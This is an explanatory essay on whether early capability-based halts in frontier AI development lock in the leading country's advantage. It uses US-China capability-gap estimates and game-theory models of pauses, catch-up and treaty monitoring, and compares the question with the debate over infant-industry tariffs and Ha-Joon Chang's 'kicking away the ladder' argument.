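# Early AI halt thresholds and the charge that they protect the leader's advantage

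## Capability triggers and the suspicion that they protect a lead

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have developers stop or slow down once AI systems reach an agreed level of ability. Whoever is ahead at that point has a stake in where the level is set. Suppose the United States, whose companies have the most capable systems, proposes that everyone stop at the level its best model has already reached. China, whose best models are some months behind, asks why the level shouldn't be set a year's progress higher, beyond what either country has reached. The American negotiators answer that nobody knows how to handle systems more capable than today's best. The Chinese negotiators reply that stopping there would keep China in second place for as long as the agreement lasts.

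Two companies could have the same dispute. In either case, the leader is the party with the most capable AI, and the follower is the party behind the leader.

### What a capability trigger is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. Developers train these systems by passing huge quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Thousands of specialised chips alter the weights step by step until the network's output improves. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It is an "open-weight" model, which means that Moonshot has published the weights and anyone can download and run it. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell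 access to their models.

Developers and governments run capability evaluations to find out what a trained model can do, because training does not measure this directly. These evaluations are batches of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs, or simulated computer networks to break into. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines ten evaluations into one index, and in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* it gave the model of that name 55 points, against a median of 27 for comparable models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It concluded that the model was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

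A capability trigger is a defined level of AI ability that, once reached, obliges developers to stop or slow development. Stopping is called a halt. Slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up is called pacing, which several American AI executives called for in 2026. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a halt as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, to last until the field has justified confidence that it can proceed without catastrophe. They want governments to build the legal and technical machinery for this (an "Off Switch") well before anyone uses it. Their definition doesn't specify when the halt begins. A capability trigger can set that point through either an individual halt, in which each developer stops only when its own systems reach the trigger, or a universal halt, in which all developers stop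 as soon as any one of them reaches it.

A cap on computing power, by contrast, limits the amount of calculation that may go into training a model. Inspectors can in principle verify compliance by checking chips and running time, without knowing what the model can do. But developers can achieve more with the same amount of computing power every year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes such a cap as the working assumption for a treaty between China and the NATO states, and points out that it would not pause AI development even if it were set below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. A capability trigger responds to improvement however the developer achieves it, but a model has to be at least partly trained before anyone can test it, and the parties have to agree on the tests.

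An early trigger lies below or near what the best systems can already do, and a late trigger lies well above it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports scores on a general progress index for 3 December 2026. The best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, scored 368, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. If a treaty used this index (purely as an illustration), a trigger at 375 would be early, and so would one at 350, which the American model has passed and the Chinese one has not. A trigger at 500 would be late for now, but models keep improving, and a trigger that is late when negotiators set it may be early by the time governments ratify it.

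### How large the lead is

The newest figure is Raschka's, which put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models on 3 December. Raschka counts back to the first day a public closed model had matched the open model's score. This compares open models with closed ones, and only incidentally China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same count, so the lag of open models is clearly not the same as the lag of Chinese models. Some Chinese models are also closed, such as Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba sells access to without publishing it. If a closed Chinese model is better than Kimi, the gap between the two countries is smaller than Raschka's figure.

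The best source for a comparison by country is the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index covering both open and closed models. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Those data end in December 2025, and the field moves quickly. For 2026, Epoch AI has a comparison of open and closed models, which shows an average gap of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that open and closed models can complete.

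The lag has tended to be longer for attacking computer systems. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates it at six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April 2026 that scored 157 and 162, and the closed frontier had by then reached 171. They also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag depended on the length of the exercise, with GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI's more recent *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the newer Chinese model did about as well as Anthropic's on three new simulated networks. The Anthropic model dates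 from June, so the lag is four months if counted to Kimi's launch in October, or five if counted to the publication of its weights in November.

Some measurements of the gap are not expressed in months, and these disagree the most. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's annual AI Index as finding that the gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a July test in which Moonshot's previous model scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%. Both findings can be correct because they measure different abilities. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (ciw.news) explains that the 2.7% comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better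 one. Arena's scale is like that of chess ratings, so the percentage difference between two scores means very little, but the American model's lead of 39 points (1,503 to 1,464) implies that voters prefer its answer about 56 times in 100. That is a slim margin in ordinary conversation, and it is very weak evidence of how well either model can break into a network.

The measured lag depends as much on the date of measurement as on the test. Kimi's lag was about 52 days at its launch in late October, 64 when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 by early December, simply because another 29 days had passed. At launch Kimi scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, as Franzen reported, and the Chinese columnist She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, passed on the company's estimate that the gap between the best open and closed models would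 shrink from 12 points to 3. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, and by 4 December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) raises a further problem with comparisons over several years, which is that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed, so no fixed set of tests suits both old and new models.

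A negotiator could reasonably assume a lag of three to five months for general ability and four to seven for cyber, but only as rough estimates. These are lags between public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Nobody has measured catch-up time, which is what matters in a halt: how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stood still.

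### Two readings of an early trigger

The case for a low threshold starts with how little anyone knows about the systems above it. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, believe the field is on course to build AI that far surpasses people, with little understanding of how it works and no robust way to control it. If they are right, nobody knows at what level a system becomes dangerous, and anyone who sets a late trigger is betting that the danger begins above it.

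Evaluations do little to reduce the risk of that bet. Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because its testers were unskilled. The tests are also often poor. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four. Ability also increases in jumps. In April 2026 AISI saw two closed models make some of the largest advances in cyber capability since its testing began. A single release could have far exceeded a trigger set slightly above the previous best. Because testing follows training, the model already exists by the time evaluators discover that it has crossed the threshold. Thieves can copy it, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

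A cautious negotiator wants a line that developers can cross without disaster, and the only capability levels with any track record are those that systems have already reached. That puts the line at or near the leader's present level, whoever the leader is. On this reading, its placement reflects the limits of experience rather than an intent to protect the leader's advantage.

The follower can accept all of this and still object to the result. A lead in AI can disappear quickly. Sixty-four days after Claude Fable 5.1 was released, anyone with enough hardware could download a Chinese model with the same score. A universal halt at today's frontier would stop followers from catching up at the moment most convenient to the leader. The leader would keep its better models through grandfathering, which lets a party retain what it had before a rule took effect even though the rule now forbids it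 to others. The leader would also have far more computing power to run them on, since 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, by the count in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The follower would keep its worse models and lose the right to improve them, an effect called lock-in.

A halt might last a very long time, because Barnett and Scher think the understanding needed to resume safely could take decades of research. Finke considers how to tell when the risk has fallen far enough an open problem, and found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specified conditions for ending the treaty altogether. A lead of a few months at signing could therefore last for decades. The follower also has grounds to suspect the timing. It cannot see the leader's private models, so it cannot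 rule out that the leader proposed a stop just after finishing the system it wanted. She Zongming has already voiced some of this distrust, remarking that the big American laboratories made a great show of calling for a brake on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026 while taking turns releasing new flagship models.

Both readings can be true of one proposal, since a low threshold may well spare both countries a catastrophe and also lock in the leader's advantage. Even a design whose purpose is plainly safety can mix the two motives. Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving the treaty, because four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the treaty started building one, the signatories could withdraw in time to stay ahead of it. That clause guards against a reckless newcomer by preserving the signatories' lead. A leader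 that fears the next generation of systems could propose exactly the same trigger as one that fears only competition, and the follower could not tell from the text which motive was behind it.

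## When an early halt helps the leader and when it helps the follower

A low trigger often favours the leader, as the follower's objection assumes, but who benefits depends more on the rules about who has to stop and who keeps what than on the level of the trigger. Suppose evaluators score the leader's best system at 100 and the follower's at 80, and the parties agree on a trigger of 90, which only the leader has passed.

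Under an individual halt triggered at 90, the leader, already at 100, must stop at once, while the follower may continue until it reaches 90. If the agreement allows grandfathering, the leader keeps its existing system and the two end at 100 against 90, which halves the leader's advantage. Under a universal halt, the leader's existing system triggers a stop for everyone on the first day, which locks in the leader's advantage at 100 against 80. If the parties instead combine an individual halt with a duty to withdraw every system above the line, the leader falls back to 90 and the follower can catch up to it.

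If the trigger is raised to 110, the leader under an individual halt climbs to 110 and waits there until the follower arrives. Grandfathering and the duty to withdraw make no difference, because nobody has a system above the trigger. Under a universal halt, everyone stops on the day the leader reaches 110, and the follower's final score depends on how fast it moved before then.

| Rule | Trigger at 90 | Trigger at 110 |
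|---|---|---|
| Individual halt with grandfathering | 100 against 90 | 110 against 110 |
| Universal halt | 100 against 80 | 110 against 90, if both advance equally fast |
| Individual halt with a duty to withdraw systems above the line | 90 against 90 | 110 against 110 |

With an individual halt and grandfathering, the leader keeps whatever part of its lead lies above the trigger. A trigger of 80 preserves all 20 points, 95 preserves five, and 100 preserves none. A trigger at exactly the leader's present level therefore hurts it most, because the leader stops today and the follower draws level as soon as it can. A trigger of 110 also ends in parity, but the leader gets there first and stays ahead until the follower catches up. A follower that rejects every trigger near the frontier without checking which of these rules apply may be rejecting the best terms it will get.

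The 90 against 90 comparison makes the duty to withdraw look better than it is. The leader's engineers would still know how they built the better system, so a leader that cheated or left the agreement could be back at 100 long before the follower got there. The scores also leave out how many copies of a system each side can run.

### When the leader would want to stop

A universal halt freezes the gap between leader and follower, so a leader that cares about its position wants the halt to begin when its lead is greatest. Take the trigger of 110 again, and suppose the leader is at 100, the follower is at 80, and the leader needs a year to reach the trigger. If the follower gains 15 points in that year, the lead shrinks from 20 points to 15, and the leader would have done better to stop at 100. If the follower gains only five, the lead grows to 25, and the leader benefits from waiting. An early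 halt therefore helps a leader that expects its lead to shrink, while a leader that expects its lead to keep growing does better with a late halt or none at all.

The follower has the opposite interest, so a follower that expects to fall further behind should be the one demanding an early halt. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* makes a similar argument about economic competition. Once feedback effects pass a critical level, even a modest initial lead can compound into extreme dominance, and the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader's momentum later.

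Leads in AI might compound because AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a scenario that shows how strong this effect could be. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer at full speed takes 18 months to cover the scale, about 15 for the first half and three for the second. A follower that stayed six months behind on that path would trail by 0.06 at the start and by about 0.7 when the leader finished. Past lags are therefore a poor guide to whether a leader's advantage is compounding, since the gap in capability can hold steady or grow rapidly while the lag in months stays the same.

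If the United States slowed AI development early, on its own, and rushed to improve security, it could end up with a larger lead over China at the levels of capability where a lead matters most. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this argument in *How to pace the US frontier*, though it accepts that the natural first guess is that slowing down would shrink the lead. The project points out that American companies cannot yet keep a determined foreign state out of their systems. If they race to superhuman AI with security this weak, China might have it almost as soon as they do. Slowing down would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

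So far the leader has cared only about its position. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the risk of disaster. In its model, two firms with no binding agreement each choose a development speed, from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady pace regardless of their choices. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Once the more capable system exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. That risk grows, or at least doesn't fall, as the gap between capability and safety widens.

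In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower races until it catches up. The leader races to some chosen distance beyond the safety line, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. So the leader trades its lead for safety, which is the opposite of what the suspicious follower expects. But it does this only when safety research is fairly close behind. When safety research is far behind, a pause would mean a long wait without growth while the existing system stayed dangerous, so the leader prefers to keep racing and hold its lead, despite the risk of disaster. This is uncomfortable because people who want a halt want it most when safety research is far behind.

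The leader's willingness to slow down also depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader is slightly ahead and exactly on the safety line. If the follower will also slow down once it draws level, the leader slows down now. If the follower will race on regardless, a temporary slowdown earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once, and that difference of about 1.5% is enough to make it race. Both outcomes are equilibria at the same level of risk, so a leader may refuse to slow down because it expects the follower to race, rightly or wrongly, and not because it wants to keep its lead.

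### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

When only the leader stops, as in the individual halt at 100, how much it gives up depends on how long the follower takes to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. That is longer than the lag itself, although a follower that has been keeping pace might be expected to cover six months' progress in six months.

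Gan splits the follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, which is progress that comes from the leader's ideas, publications and models. For instance, a follower can adopt algorithms that the leader discovered, or use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of the leader's model. Diffusion requires the follower to be behind, so as it catches up with a leader that has stopped advancing, it has less left to copy.

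Write *G* for the gap in capability, *a* for the follower's own research per month, and *δ* for the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. While the leader stands still, the follower gains *a* + *δG* a month. As *G* shrinks, the diffusion term shrinks with it, and near the end only *a* is left. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

*T\** = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG₀* / *a*

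Here *G₀* is the gap on the day the leader stops, ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research on that day.

If capability is measured in months of past progress, a six-month lag is a gap of 6 points, and the follower has been gaining 1 point a month. Suppose 0.8 of that point comes from diffusion and 0.2 from the follower's own research. Then *δ* is 0.8 divided by 6, or 0.133, and *u* is 4. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, and dividing it by 0.133 gives a catch-up time of 12.1 months. The follower covers about 4.1 of the 6 points in the first six months and needs about six more months to cover the last 1.9. With no diffusion, *a* would be 1 and the follower would catch up in six months.

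The same arithmetic applies to a leader that slows down without stopping. Gan shows that if the leader keeps moving at a steady speed *v*, the gap drifts towards (*v* − *a*) / *δ*. If the leader halved its speed, its 6-point lead would shrink to 2.25 points and stay there. The follower never overtakes as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which here is a fifth of the leader's old speed. A follower that relies mostly on diffusion can get close to the leader but cannot pass it, so pacing sets the leader back much less than it sounds.

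All of this depends on diffusion's share, which nobody has measured. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to a diffusion share of about 80%. For the same catch-up time, the share would have to be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. So the formula shows how a six-month lead can take 12 months to close, but it gives no independent evidence that China would need 12 months to catch up. Gan says the inputs are illustrative and are not estimates of what any country can do.

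These inputs seem to make the follower too weak to represent China. To depend so heavily on diffusion, the follower must be very weak at research of its own. In Gan's fitted model, it works at 13% of the leader's pace, which corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's computing power. China has received roughly a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a seventh of the computing power would give about 38% of the pace. Among the variants Gan reports, a follower at 27% catches up in 9.1 months and one at 42% in 7.6, so one at 38% would take around eight. Chinese laboratories may get less out of each chip, and the national totals don't show how much computing power each country uses for research, so eight months is no firmer than 12. But if the fitted model is wrong, it probably overestimates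 how long the follower needs to catch up, which should worry a leader.

### A fixed gap that protects less every month

Gan's main result is that a universal halt protects the leader less the longer it lasts. Such a halt looks safer for the leader because the follower stops too, which keeps the gap between them the same. But while both countries pause capability research, they keep adding chips and data centres. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every 12 months. A follower that secretly resumed work would start from the same point as on the first day of the halt, but with more computing power and research capacity.

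| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time if it secretly resumes (months) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. By month 24 research capacity has doubled twice, so *a* rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while diffusion doesn't change. This lowers *u* from 4 to 1 and the catch-up time to 5.2 months. Gan's figure of 5.74 comes from a fuller simulation, in which research also speeds up as systems improve. In both calculations, after two years of perfect compliance the leader has the same nominal lead but less than half the time to react if the follower breaks out.

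The shrinking catch-up time can eventually undo the agreement, because the parties need more monitoring when they have less time to catch a cheat, and neither will pay more for monitoring than the agreement is worth to it. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race, 3.2 for a successful breakout, and 0.6 for waiting while the other breaks out. Each country would therefore spend up to 1.5 on monitoring, the difference between restraint and a race. At the assumed price, that buys enough to deter cheating only while catch-up takes at least 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that level 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. Even with the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a secret breakout would still succeed about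 68% of the time, and the threat of discovery would only make it a bad bet on average.

These dates are illustrative, like the payoffs behind them, and Gan says no evidence guides the value of national survival or control. The direction is more reliable than the dates because it requires only growing computing power and a follower that does some research of its own. For the same reason, the problem gets worse as rivals become more alike. A follower with the leader's computing power, still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, and no agreement would hold given the assumed burden of monitoring. The follower I estimated above from China's share of computing power would also need a better bargain, because the last workable dates for the variants on either side of it are month 8.0 and month 2.5.

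However, overtaking a paused leader may not help the follower much. Gan also simulates a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader honours a full 36-month pause. The follower passes the level where the leader paused, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because the follower's research is slow once it has nobody to copy. The shrinking catch-up time therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower could use it before the leader recovered.

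For a follower judging a proposal, the rules on computing power therefore matter at least as much as the trigger. If an agreement stops capability research but lets both sides keep building data centres, the leader's advantage shrinks over time. If it also freezes new chips, the follower's catch-up time stays at 12 months, which makes the agreement easier to police but also locks in the leader's advantage more firmly.

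### Which side needs persuading

If a halt protects the leader, the leader should be keen to sign and the follower reluctant. Two game-theory models give opposite results on whether that is true.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be in a country's own interest to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. Two countries each choose once between racing and pausing. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would be a catastrophe for both. Pausing removes that risk but makes it harder to beat a rival that races. Depending on how far apart the countries are and how much they fear a catastrophe, the game has four possible outcomes:

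- In "Safe Harmony", both fear catastrophe enough to pause.
- In "Preemption", both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe.
- In "Trust", each would pause if it were sure of the other, and would race if it weren't.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races.

Their formulas show when Subversion occurs. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty about the technology is low, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader then pauses, even if the follower races, once the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 1.4 times the value of a safe victory. The follower doesn't pause until this ratio reaches 3.6. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the follower uses the leader's pause to try to overtake. If the countries are level, Subversion doesn't occur. Both race until the ratio reaches 1.6, and from there to 8.9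 they are in Trust, where each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

The leader is easier to persuade to pause than the follower. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause by both countries removes the danger without changing the odds of winning. Somebody still wins, and the leader's chance is still 88%. The leader should welcome that, but a follower with a 12% chance has little reason to give up its one gamble. The model also has the countries choose only once, assumes that they fear a catastrophe equally, and ends the contest as soon as one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues list all three as simplifications that later work could drop.

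Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees. Such a guarantee is a small security processor attached to an AI chip. It lets the chip's owner prove to others what the chip has and hasn't done, or stops the chip from breaking agreed rules. The report is mainly about how these devices could help solve international security problems, but part of an appendix covers whether rival states would want to enter a treaty. In the model, the treaty is worth 1 to each side. Outside it, a country's expected payoff is the value of winning, times its chance of winning, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe. A country joins if that product is below 1.

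A leader far enough ahead might not want to join. Aarne and Petrie think that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning could find the treaty worthwhile on plausible assumptions, but the margin is narrow. In their example, victory is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so this leader would expect 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.08 from racing. That is more than the treaty's value of 1, so it would stay out. It would join if the risk rose to about 17%. At lower risks, they suggest, the follower could offer concessions until the treaty was worth more to the leader than the race. The follower, with its 20% chance of winning, expects only 0.27 from racing and should be eager to sign.

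The two models differ mainly in what the agreement does to the lead. Aarne and Petrie say their agreement is in effect a very equal one, so the leader has to give something up to join. The pause in Roussel and colleagues preserves the leader's odds, so the follower has to give something up instead. Gan's agreement also preserves each country's share of control, and the follower is again the more reluctant party. If the leader could expect 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last workable date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8. In each model, the reluctant party is the one that the assumed terms treat worse. A real government's reluctance may also reflect only the terms on offer, so it is weak evidence of how much either side fears a catastrophe.

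The models also conflict over whether a wide gap makes an agreement easier. A wide gap helps in Gan's model, because a cheating follower needs longer to close it, but hurts in Aarne and Petrie's, because a leader that expects to win has less reason to join. Both effects could be real, and Gan acknowledges that they would work against each other and that the model does not connect them. Fudenberg and Koh leave out diffusion, so their follower closes the gap on a paused leader at full speed. If Gan is right about diffusion, they overstate how quickly a leader loses its lead by pausing, and therefore how reluctant it would be to pause. Finke, who doesn't model the choice formally, also expects a country's incentives at signing to depend sensitively on the size of the gap.

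Some critics doubt that any terms would suit both sides. The AI Futures Project has proposed Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause together in 2035 and resume in 2040. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's generous terms for China, including access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington reject it, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment.

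Whether anything lies between those two depends on how bad it is to lose. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the treaty creates 2 units of value, of which the leader needs 1.08 and the follower 0.27, so there is plenty of room for a deal if they can divide the gains freely. But this assumes that defeat by a rival is worth zero, the same as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie call unrealistic. If defeat is worth 0.5 units, the leader needs 1.17 and the follower 0.63, which leaves only 0.2 to bargain over. If it is worth more than about 0.72, no division satisfies both, and Friedman is right.

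## Trade rules: did rich countries deny others the policies they had used?

Long before AI, people suspected leaders of favouring rules that keep them in front. The best-known version of this charge concerns tariffs (taxes on imports) and comes from the German economist Friedrich List. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), List accused Britain of building its industry and shipping behind tariffs and navigation laws, then preaching free trade to countries that had not yet built theirs. He called this a common trick, in which whoever reaches the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up" so that nobody can follow.

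The accusation rests on the infant-industry argument, which Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury Secretary, set out in 1791. A new industry can't compete with experienced foreign producers at first, because much of their advantage is knowledge they gained by producing. If the government protects the industry for a while, its firms may learn enough to survive on their own. A country whose firms learned this way would be denying other countries the same chance if it persuaded them to give up their tariffs.

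List was a little early. Britain didn't repeal the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, until 1846, and it kept most other tariffs until after 1860. In 1841–45 British customs revenue still came to 32% of the value of imports, against 18% in France. (That measure also counts duties on goods such as tea, which protected no British producer.)

### Chang's version of the charge

The economist Ha-Joon Chang, then at Cambridge, used the phrase as the title of a 2002 book and summarized his argument the next year in an article for Foreign Policy In Focus, *Kicking Away the Ladder*. Chang argues that nearly every country that is now rich promoted its young industries while it was catching up, and that Britain and the United States, the supposed homes of free trade, used tariffs most aggressively. In 1721 Robert Walpole's government raised British duties on foreign manufactures, cut duties on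 raw materials, and extended export subsidies. Chang takes the later tariff rates from the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

| Average tariff on manufactured goods (%) | 1820 | 1875 | 1913 | 1931 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 45–55 | 0 | 0 | no figure | 23 |
| United States | 35–45 | 40–50 | 44 | 48 | 14 |
| Germany (Prussia in 1820) | 8–12 | 4–6 | 13 | 21 | 26 |

Chang also points out that Britain gave up its tariffs when its manufacturers led the world, and that the United States began to champion free trade after 1945, when its own industry had no serious rival. Both then urged poorer countries to open their markets. In recent decades rich countries have done this through the conditions on World Bank and International Monetary Fund loans, and through the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Yet income per head in developing countries grew by about 3% a year between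 1960 and 1980, when many of them protected their industries, and by only about 1.5% a year in the next two decades, after most had opened up. Chang concludes that rich countries are denying poorer ones the policies they used to get rich themselves.

The charge applies to patents as well as tariffs. TRIPS, the 1994 agreement on intellectual property, came out of the same negotiations that created the WTO and obliges members to offer patents lasting at least 20 years in almost every field of technology, including medicines. Some countries that are now rich once had no patent law. Switzerland refused to introduce one until 1907, which, on Chang's account, let its chemical and drug firms take German ideas. The Netherlands abolished its patent law in 1869 and did without one until 1912. Once rich, such countries became keen defenders of patents. Prospect's *Free trade fallacy* quotes Chang's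 description of them as "poachers turned gamekeepers". TRIPS gives poorer countries extra years to comply, but after that they face largely the same obligations as everyone else.

### Growth because of protection, or despite it

In the most useful criticism of the book, Douglas Irwin (2004), a trade economist at Dartmouth College, accepted that rich countries once had high tariffs but denied that this explains their wealth. The United States also had widespread literacy, broad ownership of land, stable government, and a huge internal market with free trade, so it could have grown despite bad trade policy. Irwin also cited work by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry, who found that America overtook Britain in income per head largely through higher productivity in services, which tariffs don't protect.

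Irwin's other main objection is to Chang's choice of cases. Chang looks at countries that succeeded and finds that they protected their industries, but doesn't check whether countries that failed protected theirs even more. Irwin compares this to a doctor who studies only long-lived people and notices that some of them smoked.

In *Did you actually read the book?* (2007), Chang replied to critics of a later book who were dismissing one success after another as an exception. He argued that if virtually every success is an exception to free trade, the rule means nothing, and that protection is usually necessary for development but not sufficient. This answers part of Irwin's complaint, because countries that protected their industries and failed don't refute a claim that protection is necessary. Only countries that succeeded without it could do that. Switzerland and the Netherlands did succeed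 with low tariffs, but Chang counts them in his favour because they broke with orthodoxy in another way, by refusing patents. He counts Singapore because of its state-owned companies. If any departure from free-market policy is enough, almost no country could count against the claim. Germany, List's own country, is also a difficult case because it industrialised with some of the lowest tariffs in Europe. Chang credits its schools, roads and subsidies instead.

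National histories can't settle this, because we can't observe how the United States would have developed in the nineteenth century without its tariff. Newer studies compare regions or industries with different levels of protection within the same country.

The cleanest test of trade protection comes from Napoleon's attempt, starting in 1806, to keep British goods out of Europe. The blockade worked much better in the north than in the south, where smugglers could go through Gibraltar, Malta and later Spain. Getting goods from London to northern France therefore became far more expensive, while the cost of getting them to the south changed little. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015) uses that difference to study machine cotton spinning, a British invention that French firms had been slow to adopt. Geography and war, rather than lobbyists or ministers, decided which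 regions got protection. Napoleon even disliked the cotton industry because it relied on imported raw material.

Between 1803 and 1812, the number of mechanical spindles in the French Empire rose from about 380,000 to 1.4 million, with the largest increases along the English Channel. Juhász compared 88 administrative districts before and during the blockade. She found that a district at the 75th percentile of the rise in trade costs added more capacity than one at the 25th, and that the difference was roughly equal to the average district's capacity in 1812. Wool and leather, which France traded less with Britain, showed no such pattern. The advantage in spinning lasted, as each extra spindle that protection had produced by 1812 was associated with about three more in 1840 and five or six in 1887.

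This is good evidence that a follower can learn behind a trade barrier, although the benefit to the wider economy was smaller and shorter-lived. Juhász (2018) reports higher industrial output per head in the favoured regions up to the second half of the century but not later. France also kept tariffs on British cotton after the war, so the mills' survival doesn't prove they could have matched British prices, though rising French cotton exports suggest some could. Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that infant-industry arguments really only work for countries behind the technological frontier.

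Between 1973 and 1979, South Korea's government deliberately promoted six groups of industries: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Its main reason was fear that American troops would leave and that it could not arm itself. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) compared these industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. Output in the favoured industries grew by over 100% more than elsewhere, and labour productivity ended up more than 15% higher. They also became 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets, and some of the benefits appeared only after the programme ended.

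The planners had picked industries they thought had potential, partly by copying Japan, so some of this growth might have come anyway. Lane checks for this by looking at earlier trends and at the same industries abroad, and the results hold up. But the study doesn't measure what the programme cost the country. It is also only partly about trade, since Korea's main tool was cheap credit, with interest rates about 5 percentage points below those on ordinary loans.

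By contrast, the American evidence, which matters most to Chang's story, suggests that tariffs generally hurt productivity. Klein and Meissner (2024), in *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?*, studied more than 80 industries between 1870 and 1909. Many American tariffs were fixed sums per unit, so when foreign prices fell, the tariff rose as a percentage of the price without any decision by Congress. Using those accidental changes, they found that higher tariffs lowered output per worker, probably by drawing in small, unproductive firms. They estimated that cutting the average tariff from 31% to 18.5% would have raised output per worker by about 55%. That looks too large to believe, and a simple correlation in the same data implies a gain of only about 3%, but both figures link lower tariffs to higher productivity. Tariffs may have helped a group of new industries, such as electrical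 equipment and advanced chemicals, but that estimate is shaky, and those industries made up only 6–8% of manufacturing output.

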